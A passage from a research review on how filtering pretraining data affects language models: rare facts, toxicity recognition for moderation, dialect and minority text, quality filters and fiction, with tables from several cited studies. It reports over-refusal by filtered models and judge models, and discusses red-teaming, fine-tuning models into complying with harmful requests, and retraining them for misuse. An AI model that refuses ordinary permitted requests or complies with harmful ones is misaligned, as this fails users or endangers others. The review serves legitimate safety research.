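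A model that isn't given the right passage has to find it first. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding a search step made models depend much less on how many training documents mentioned a fact, but the search still worked somewhat less well for rare facts.

A model also has to realise that it needs to search. Calderon and colleagues describe the same difficulty with reasoning, which helps only if the model recognises that its first answer isn't good enough. Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 Conference USA men's tournament. Nobody did, but a model that hasn't learned what the deleted Wikipedia page said may name a plausible college from memory without searching. If it does search, it may look for a winner and settle on the team with the best regular-season record. Knowing that sports leagues everywhere were shutting down that spring would make the model more likely to question the premise,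 but a filter that reacts to mentions of COVID-19 reduces that knowledge too.

Many people run open-weight models on their own computers without a search tool, so they have to rely on the facts the model learned in training. Open-weight models are also the ones whose training data developers have the strongest reason to filter.

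## Recognising harmful content for moderation and red-teaming

Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data can make a model worse at recognising such text, an ability that moderation and red-teaming rely on. Websites use language models to find threats and abuse in users' posts. AI developers use them as safety classifiers, which check a chatbot's requests and replies, and as filters for the next model's training data. Red-teamers, who try to make AI systems misbehave to find their faults, use models to write test cases and judge the replies. A chatbot also needs to recognise harmful content to decide whether to refuse a request.

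Models learn what abuse looks like by reading it, along with the replies and commentary that show how people take it. A few clear examples are not enough because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, whether a text is harmful depends on its context. For example, "Go back to where you came from" is advice when said to a lost hiker but abuse when shouted at an immigrant.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest a further reason. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than that space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement and measure it as

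Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. They trained tiny models with a four-dimensional space on 12 patterns and varied how often some of the patterns appeared. The rare patterns were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the average as they became more common. In a model that has read few insults, the direction for insults might nearly coincide with the one for, say, anger, and a classifier built on that model would confuse the two. But these models were far too small to show that this happens in real ones.

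### Toxicity filters of increasing strength

Longpre and colleagues, who ran the quality-filter experiment described earlier, also ran the first large experiment on this loss. They filtered C4 for toxicity using Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. The tool sometimes mistakes harmless text, including dialect, for abuse. For each of five thresholds, the researchers removed all documents that scored above it and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They trained another model using an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. They also tried a word-list filter, which removes any document that contains an obscene word.

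They then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, and DynaHate covers hate speech in several rounds of deliberately difficult examples. The scores are AUC values, the percentage chance that the model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 50. The last column of the table gives the average percentage change across the four tests.

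| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
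| Above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
| Word list | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |

The average fell with each stricter threshold. The same happened on the Pile, another large text collection, where the strictest filter lowered the average by 2.7%. Individual test scores are noisier than the average. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for a model trained on all of C4, and the two differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames. The model trained with the inverse filter scored higher than both sets on all four tests.

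Most of the loss was on the hardest test, round 4 of DynaHate. Under the strictest filter, the score on that test fell by 8.6 points, a quarter of the model's lead over random guessing, while the ToxiGen score fell by only 0.9 points. A developer who tested only with ToxiGen would have seen almost no loss.

The reduction in training text doesn't explain the loss in toxicity recognition. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the code and mathematics from the Pile, 19% of the text, toxicity recognition rose by 0.2%, but it fell by 1.6% when they removed the same amount with a toxicity filter. Removing the books, which made up only 7% of the text but had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, lowered it by 1.3%.

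The filters did reduce toxic output. Given harmless opening words, the model trained on all of C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 41.8% of prompts. The strictest filter cut this to 19.8%, while the inverse filter raised it to 49.6%. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and to control what it writes by other means afterwards.

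Toxicity filters also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. The next table shows the change in points, by question source, relative to the model trained on all the data. The average also includes a seventh group, questions that their makers edited to be harder.

| Documents removed | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedicine | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
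| Least toxic (below 0.06) | +0.4 | −1.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +4.1 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +0.2 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that these losses may come from having less data. That is possible, but their quality filters removed up to 54% of C4 and still raised the average. The biomedical score fell by 3 points once the filter had removed 5% of the text, and barely changed after that. If the drop isn't noise, a fairly small group of documents may have caused it. In this experiment, a developer could have seen from a broad average that something was wrong, but not that toxicity recognition had declined.

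### Adding text from 4chan

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures of C4, which served as clean text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two training seeds per mixture. To test recognition, they gave the models four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. Recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew.

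MMLU and eight other tests would not have shown a developer that the clean corpus made the model a worse moderator. MMLU scores for models trained on equal numbers of tokens were 31.2%, 31.5%, 32.1%, 32.4%, 32.8% and 31.4%, from the cleanest mixture to the most toxic. The range is 1.6 points, which a change of seed could produce. The average of the other eight tests, which include HellaSwag and PIQA, was 51% or 52% for every mixture.

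Part of the improvement may come from extra training. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with the most 4chan text trained on 25.7 billion tokens, while those with none trained on 20.1 billion. 4chan is also an extreme source, and they warn that a 25% share of it is deliberately exaggerated and not a recommendation.

They also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. Probes for toxicity were about 1 point more accurate, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The gain was small but statistically significant, and the number of very accurate probes also grew.

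In the timing experiment described earlier, Sam and colleagues similarly found that probes separated safe from harmful web pages more cleanly when the rewritten and marked harmful pages entered training earlier, even though the models' average benchmark scores barely differed. Models that got this material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests, as expected if they were better at telling the two kinds of text apart. But the markers had taught some of these models to flag harmful passages directly, so the result is stronger evidence about labelled harmful text than about raw harmful text. Before post-training, the model that had read only safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful requests under ordinary sampling.

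### Recognising a subject the model never studied

Rathi and Radford, however, report results that seem to show that models can still recognise content filtered from their training data. They used probes to test whether models they had trained without medicine could still tell medical tokens from other tokens. The filtered models were only slightly worse at this than the unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

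Rathi and Radford explain that a filtered model only has to separate text like its training data from text unlike it. It can identify medical terms simply because they look unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on polite text has still read nearly all the words that people use in insults, just not used as insults.

If this explanation is right, a filtered model should struggle to distinguish between two unfamiliar topics. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering were much worse at this than the unfiltered model, but models trained with document filtering were not, probably because document filtering leaves more medical text in the corpus. The models in this test had only 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the study, so the gap may shrink in larger models, as it did for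 medical text in general.

Filtering a field out of pretraining data matters for safety classifiers because their difficult decisions usually fall within that field. One user asks how to store a flu vaccine, and another asks how to make a flu virus spread more easily. A model trained without virology may flag both questions as unfamiliar without being able to tell which is harmful. If a developer trains it to refuse unfamiliar biology, it will also refuse a pharmacist who asks about storing the vaccine.

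The kind of filter also affects whether a model can learn which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it seldom refused ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Most published filters for weapons text, including those of O'Brien and colleagues, remove whole documents.

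### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues try to explain why results on filtering conflict. Their models, trained on data with weapons-related biology filtered out, were hard to retrain for misuse. Filtering out toxic and generally harmful text had not made other models consistently harder to attack, and had sometimes made them easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. They suspect that it doesn't work for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request, because a model can show these without precise knowledge and may need to understand a tendency before it can resist it. They call this speculation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than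 for narrower behaviours.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, toxicity was much easier to suppress in a model whose training data was 10% 4chan text than in one trained only on clean text. Before any further treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts against 41.4 for the clean model. The researchers then used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity while it generates text. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3.

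Two studies of finished models also suggest that recognising harm and causing it are separate abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deleted the parameters most involved in writing harmful responses. The model then wrote far fewer of them, but it could still largely detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three coding models on harmful examples until they complied with most harmful requests. Probes on the models' later layers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.97.

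A developer who wants a model that recognises harm without causing it therefore has some reason to change the model after pretraining rather than change its training text. But the researchers' models had probably already learned about harm from ordinary web text during pretraining, before the changes were made, so the results don't show how well a model can recognise harm if it has read very little about it.

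The distinction between knowledge and tendencies also doesn't predict very well which kinds of recognition a filter will damage. Recognising hate speech takes a lot of precise knowledge. For example, neo-Nazis use the number 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler", and a moderator who doesn't know this will see only a number. Some of these codes appear on few websites outside the forums that a toxicity filter removes, so a model can lose them as it can any other rare fact. Recognising a medical question, by contrast, takes very little knowledge of medicine.

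In both sets of experiments, the models did worse mainly on the harder distinctions. They could still tell medicine from other subjects and the more obvious kinds of abuse from harmless text, but they were worse at separating two branches of medicine and at recognising the hate speech in DynaHate's later rounds. How fine the distinction is may therefore predict the loss better than whether the filtered text contains facts or attitudes. This interpretation rests on only a few experiments, which used different models and different measures of recognition, and no study appears to have applied both kinds of filter to otherwise identical models.

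### Making up for the loss later

A developer could argue that none of this matters because a model can moderate from written instructions. Companies already have policies that define harassment and threats, and they can put these policies in the model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts given in the prompt, so a filtered model should be able to make some use of a policy too.

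The direct evidence is less encouraging, though it comes from small models. Li and colleagues instructed their models to keep all outputs respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content, then gave them prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The instruction barely changed the toxicity score of the model trained on clean text (31.15 to 31.00), but it lowered the score of the model trained with 10% 4chan text from 46.08 to 24.84, below the clean model's. On ToxiGen prompts, it lowered the clean model's score by 9 points and the other's by 20. These results measure what a model writes, not how well it moderates, but they suggest that an instruction to avoid toxic content means little to a model that hasn't learned what toxic content is. The four worked examples in the recognition test didn't remove the difference between the models either.

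A longer policy in the prompt, with many more examples, might help a model recognise harmful content, especially if the model is stronger. But for weapons, a policy detailed enough to separate vaccine research from dangerous work would have to contain some of the knowledge that the filter removed from the training data, so the developer would have to keep the prompt secret.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples looks more promising. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each before testing them. The filtered models still did worse, but the average loss was under 2% for all but the strictest filter. The researchers didn't test recognition before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the labels had narrowed the gap. Results on ToxiGen hint that they did narrow it. Scores hardly differed between Longpre and colleagues' fine-tuned models, while the models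 that Li and colleagues only prompted did better with every addition of toxic text to their pretraining data.

Labelled data can also teach a classifier to recognise kinds of harm that it handled badly before. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports a test of Hate-BERT, a model specialised in hate speech, on web pages with a wider range of harmful content. Hate-BERT found only 29% of the harmful pages, with an F1 score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it found 78%, with an F1 score of 0.81. A classifier that the researchers built from Longformer, a general model, scored 0.85. About half of that lead could come from Longformer's ability to read longer passages, since doubling the passage length raised its score by 0.02. Specialising in hate speech therefore gave Hate-BERT no visible advantage after fine-tuning. But neither model was compared with a version trained on filtered text, so these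 results don't measure the effect of filtering.

The Longformer classifier scored 0.85 on toxic text as a whole, but its F1 score for hate and violence alone was 0.51. Judging by the DynaHate scores, a developer who relies on fine-tuning to repair a filtered model would need to check each kind of harm separately, starting with the hardest.

The remaining option is to keep a separate moderation model trained on unfiltered text. This is close to Kyle O'Brien's idea of a second model for biologists, trained further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford suggest the same arrangement for closed models.

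Training a separate moderation model on toxic text takes little compute and is fairly safe. The Longformer classifier has only 149 million parameters and only labels text, so it gives little help to anyone who wants to write abuse. Longpre and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the training data did. The moderation model may not need much harmful text either. When Rathi and Radford built the classifier for their medical filter, making medical papers half of its pretraining text changed its F1 score on held-out web pages only from 0.880 to 0.877. The ordinary educational web pages in its pretraining text already contained some medicine, and adding more didn't improve the score.

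Providing a moderation model is harder for weapons content. A model that can tell dangerous virology from harmless virology has to know virology, so it is the kind of model the developer filtered its training data to avoid releasing. A company can run such a model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model would have to do without it or pay someone else for moderation.

A developer also has to make sure that the separate model was pretrained on unfiltered text. Beam's developers trained a second model for safety and merged its abilities with those of their main model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, both started from the same pretrained model, whose training data they had filtered for harmful and sexual content. The safety model might have learned to recognise such content from its post-training data, but its pretraining had the same gaps as the main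 model's.

Even with a separate moderator, the main model still needs to recognise harm itself. The moderator can block a toxic message before the user sees it, but it can't help the main model find a better answer or notice that the person asking for a home address plans to stalk someone.

### Red-teaming

No study appears to have measured how useful a filtered model is for red-teaming, but the evidence on toxic writing suggests it would be less useful for producing test cases. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text. That is good for a chatbot, but someone testing a moderation system wants varied, realistic abuse and would get less of it from the same number of attempts. The filter may also have narrowed the range of abuse the model can write, which the share of toxic outputs doesn't measure.

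Red-teamers testing whether a chatbot gives away dangerous medical or biological information also need to know whether its answers are correct, because a confident but wrong answer is much less dangerous. In an example from Rathi and Radford, a model filtered with loss masking was asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, and its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model with such gaps can't grade another system's answers on the subject.

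The pruned model in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* might still judge harmful content reasonably well, since it kept most of its ability to detect and explain harm, but it would write poor test cases. When researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it largely regained the ability to write harmful responses, but some of them had the right structure and no usable content. Such test cases could make a system look safer than it is, because they would lack the details a real attacker would supply.

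Refusals would complicate any measurement of red-teaming ability. A post-trained model may decline to write abusive test cases even if it is able to, so a low count of usable cases could reflect refusal or inability. Researchers could compare models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data before post-training, or give both the same brief training in red-teaming, and then count how many known faults in a test system each model finds.

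## Dialects, informal language and fiction

Toxicity filters react mainly to wording, and plenty of harmless writing uses the same words as abuse. Friends swear at each other for fun, people write about being gay or Muslim, and novelists write threatening dialogue. Perspective API, which Longpre and colleagues used for their toxicity filters, gave a toxicity score of 0.95 out of 1 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, and 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) includes both texts, which a language model wrote, as examples of the tool's probable mistakes.

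Filters make more systematic mistakes about people. Their classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with those labels. Labellers who don't know African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones. The classifier then treats a dialect or the name of a group as a sign of abuse, and the filter removes text by and about the minorities it should protect.

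### What a word list removed from C4

The crudest filter is a word list. C4, the web collection that Longpre and colleagues later used, excludes every page that contains even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its word blocklist and looked at what the blocklist had removed. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. They also read some of the removed pages that mentioned gay people. Of the pages containing "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and 36% of those containing "gay" were neither. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

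They then estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in the English typical of Hispanic areas, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages.

The 42% figure is less certain than it looks, because the dialect model works poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers read a sample of C4 pages that the model had classified as African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated over 90% likely. Many pages were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne, so part of what the blocklist removed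 was junk. But Deas and colleagues also counted 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found that the blocklist had made all of them rarer. The blocklist therefore did remove real dialect, though probably not at exactly the rate that Dodge and colleagues give.

### What happened to models trained on filtered text

Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text from and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind filtered C4 with Perspective API at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and another on all of C4. These thresholds are very strict. The researchers write that a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 would be advisable for moderating comments.

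The table shows each model's loss on three kinds of text and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The "least toxic" pages have toxicity scores below 0.1, and the "most toxic" pages have scores of at least 0.5. The last row is for a smaller model trained on all of C4.

| Filter threshold | Share of C4 kept | Loss, least toxic pages | Loss, most toxic pages | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
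|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| None (417 million parameters) | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

The mildest filter barely changed the loss on the least toxic pages but raised perplexity on the most toxic ones by a factor of 1.7. Only 0.6% of C4's pages are in the most toxic group, so the rise adds about 0.003 to the average loss. It is still a concern because the group may include text that isn't abusive. In Welbl and colleagues' sample of tweets, 27.9% of those in African American English scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English.

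They also measured loss on the tweets directly. The unfiltered model was already much worse on African American English tweets than on the others, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 (a perplexity of about 252 against 118). Filtering raised the loss on both kinds of tweet, but more on the African American English ones.

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering also raised the loss on text about every group, and raised it most for marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both. After filtering, the loss was higher for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most. The paper shows the size of each increase in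 a chart instead of a table.

When Welbl and colleagues prompted the unfiltered model with the beginnings of tweets, Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 72% of the African American tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters read 100 continuations of each kind and gave them almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 respectively. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the difference Perspective API found between the dialects was the tool's error.

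Xu and colleagues found larger effects with methods that make an already trained model less toxic. They applied these methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and tested it on harmless tweets in African American English, their equivalents in White-aligned English, and a separate set of harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. One method, which steers the model away from toxicity as it generates text, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

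Another method combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on harmless comments. Without it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the method's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared short continuations from GPT-2 with those from the altered models. The altered models lost more quality when the prompt was in African American English, and they tended to change the subject.

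These methods are not pretraining filters, and nobody would deploy a model at the strongest setting. The method closest to a filter, further training on harmless comments, also widened the gap between the dialects. Xu and colleagues point out that a speaker of African American English would have to switch to standard English for such a model to work properly.

### Newer corpora and filters

Both sets of experiments date from 2021, when the models were small and the filters cruder. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025, *What Are They Filtering Out?*) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Word lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose developers used rules and lists to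 remove profanity from their web text.

Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in 12 large, mostly English collections of training text. They also ran 16 automated filters, which score language, toxicity or quality, on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and White-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American English.

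The 0.12% of Dolma, one of the 12 collections, that is labelled as the dialect is still about 3 million documents, though many may be mislabelled. A large model might learn the dialect fairly well from that much text, as Rathi and Radford's larger models learned more biology from what their medical filter left in. No study appears to have tested this for dialects.

Switching off the filter would not solve the problem either. The three native speakers judged that 28.9% of the dialect texts remaining in C4 were inappropriate for a model to imitate and 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, and the word list had already removed many worse texts. About half of the texts with dialect features did not seem to be written by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts, which imitate the dialect to sell things. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be better training text, and most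 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep them than song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online.

A developer may also want a model that understands a dialect without writing in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Losing the ability to understand a dialect is more harmful than losing the ability to write it, and harder to notice, because a chatbot's replies in standard English don't show how much of the user's message it misread.

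The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The list of sexual words, which C4's makers also used, flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% about men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Using a classifier instead of a list can therefore remove most of a bias, at least for one group.

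At least one of the four filters had already flagged each of these sentences, so the rates show which filter caught them. The list would flag far fewer than 76.8% of ordinary sentences about transgender people. The almost perfect rate for Central Americans may also come from a small number of similar websites.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence that a classifier had flagged as toxic, which describes how doctors scrape a wart to look for tiny blood clots. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the students would probably have kept a smaller share of the flagged sentences in an ordinary sample.

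None of these newer studies trained a model, so they show which text is removed but not which capabilities a model loses. Welbl and colleagues' 2021 experiment is still the best evidence of that loss.

### Quality filters and informal writing

Quality filters also remove informal writing. They drop text that doesn't resemble writing the developer considers good, or that breaks simple rules about length and repetition, whether or not it looks harmful.

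Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, so they could compare similar writing from different places.

Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 point out of 100, and so did a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation in scores. The subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used words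 such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others.

The filter scored articles from unreliable news sites about as high as those from reliable ones, so its scores did not measure accuracy. They didn't measure literary merit either, since poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored below fan fiction.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to learn who had written the site. One filter, the set of rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but only 19% from law firms and other legal sites. It also removed only 19% of pages from a group of sites that looked like personal blogs, so a casual style did not in itself make a page likely to be removed. The pages it removed most often were lists of products or came from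 sites that rely on pictures. It removed 38% of illustrators' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia, but some of the language filters failed to recognise English pages from places where people mix English with other languages.

Developers usually remove low-quality text before they apply a safety filter, so a comparison of models trained with and without the safety filter can correctly show no harm to dialects even when both models read them badly. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Deas and colleagues used as a baseline, has only about 16,000 documents in African American English among 1.8 billion. A safety filter that removed all of them would hardly change a model trained on that collection, because the quality filter had already left so few.

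### How filters remove fiction

Dark fiction has most of the features that trigger filters. Alice Walker's Pulitzer Prize-winning novel *The Color Purple* consists of letters, many in African American English, and opens with a girl's account of rape. A filter might remove it for the dialect, the sexual violence, or both.

Novels are also long. If one in every hundred passages of 1,000 words contains a word on a list, a short web page will usually pass, but the chance that a novel of 90,000 words contains at least one listed word is

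1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60%

C4 shows the same tendency on a smaller scale. According to Dodge and colleagues' counts, the word list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A developer can reduce this effect by splitting books into passages and filtering each one separately, but the model then trains on novels without their murder scenes.

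Books scored high for both toxicity and quality in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, so removing toxic content conflicts with keeping good prose.

Classifiers trained on modern web text also have trouble with older books. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army" and to text with many capital letters. In one collection of newspapers, the word "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

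They therefore built their own classifier, using scores from a language model as labels. It rates texts from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, including violence. They add a content warning to the mildly toxic texts and rewrite the worst ones instead of deleting them. This preserves scarce historical text, but a villain's dialogue may no longer sound villainous after rewriting. The language models they tried as labellers were also very sensitive to any description of a violent event, which most adventure stories contain.

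Filters for text about AI are especially likely to remove science fiction. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, they lost stories that name HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and any other story with a robot and the word "kills". They also added documents, including science fiction passages and film plot summaries in which an AI faces a temptation and chooses well. The filtered data and these additions together would contain plenty of science fiction, but most of the text about machines would show them behaving well.

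The filter may have the effect a developer wants on the model's own conduct, but it might leave the model poor at writing a frightening machine or discussing films that feature one. Nobody appears to have tested this, and none of Tice and colleagues' seven ability tests involves stories. The damage would probably be limited to science fiction about dangerous machines, since the filter keeps most text about human villains.

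### A measured loss on passages from novels

Welbl and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a test that uses passages from novels, are the closest thing to a measured loss in fiction. Accuracy fell with each stricter filter, from 50.1% to 34.9%. General weakness can't explain all of this fall, because the model with the strictest filter scored 7 points lower on LAMBADA than the unfiltered model of 417 million parameters, even though it predicted Wikipedia and the least toxic web pages slightly better.

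In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, LAMBADA scores moved by 7 points for reasons unrelated to fiction, so the falls at the two milder thresholds could be noise. A fall of 15 points is less likely to be noise. Longer documents may also be more likely to score above a very low threshold and be removed, and a model trained on fewer of them might get worse at following any long passage, fictional or not.

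Longpre and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter lowered scores on questions about stories by only 1.4 points, but it kept 61% of C4, while Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter kept 22%. The questions also test reading rather than writing, and a model might understand a villain without being able to write one.

### How researchers judge creative writing

No study appears to have compared stories written by a model trained with a safety filter and a model trained without one. Given the text that filters remove, one would expect filtering to weaken a model's villains, conflict and narrative voice and to narrow its range of style, but apparently no one has measured these losses. Measuring them would be difficult because each of the usual ways of judging creative writing misses something.

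Human raters usually see very short texts. Welbl and colleagues' raters scored continuations of up to 100 tokens for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt. The strictest filter lowered clarity from 0.98 to 0.97 and consistency from 0.92 to 0.90 and left grammar at 0.98, although the filtered model lost 15 points on LAMBADA. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers compared continuations of only 30 tokens. At that length, a rater can notice nonsense or a change of subject, but not whether a character keeps the same voice for a chapter.

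Raters also disagree on questions of taste. In Deas and colleagues' study, three native speakers agreed well on whether a text sounded like a native speaker wrote it, but no better than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype. Literary prizes are not a neutral standard either. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which white authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes and men had won 84%.

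Language models are cheaper judges and can read whole stories. The Gaperon developers used one to rate story continuations and found a decline that the benchmark scores had not shown, so the method can work. But a judge may be biased against dark material. When Arnett and colleagues asked several models to score historical texts for toxicity, Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to refuse and often gave the highest score to texts that people had scored lower, while GPT-3.5 tended to score lower than people. If a judge treats violence as a flaw, a filtered model that writes milder stories could score higher than an unfiltered one even if it has lost some ability to write fiction.

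Diversity measures don't depend on taste. A common one is

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

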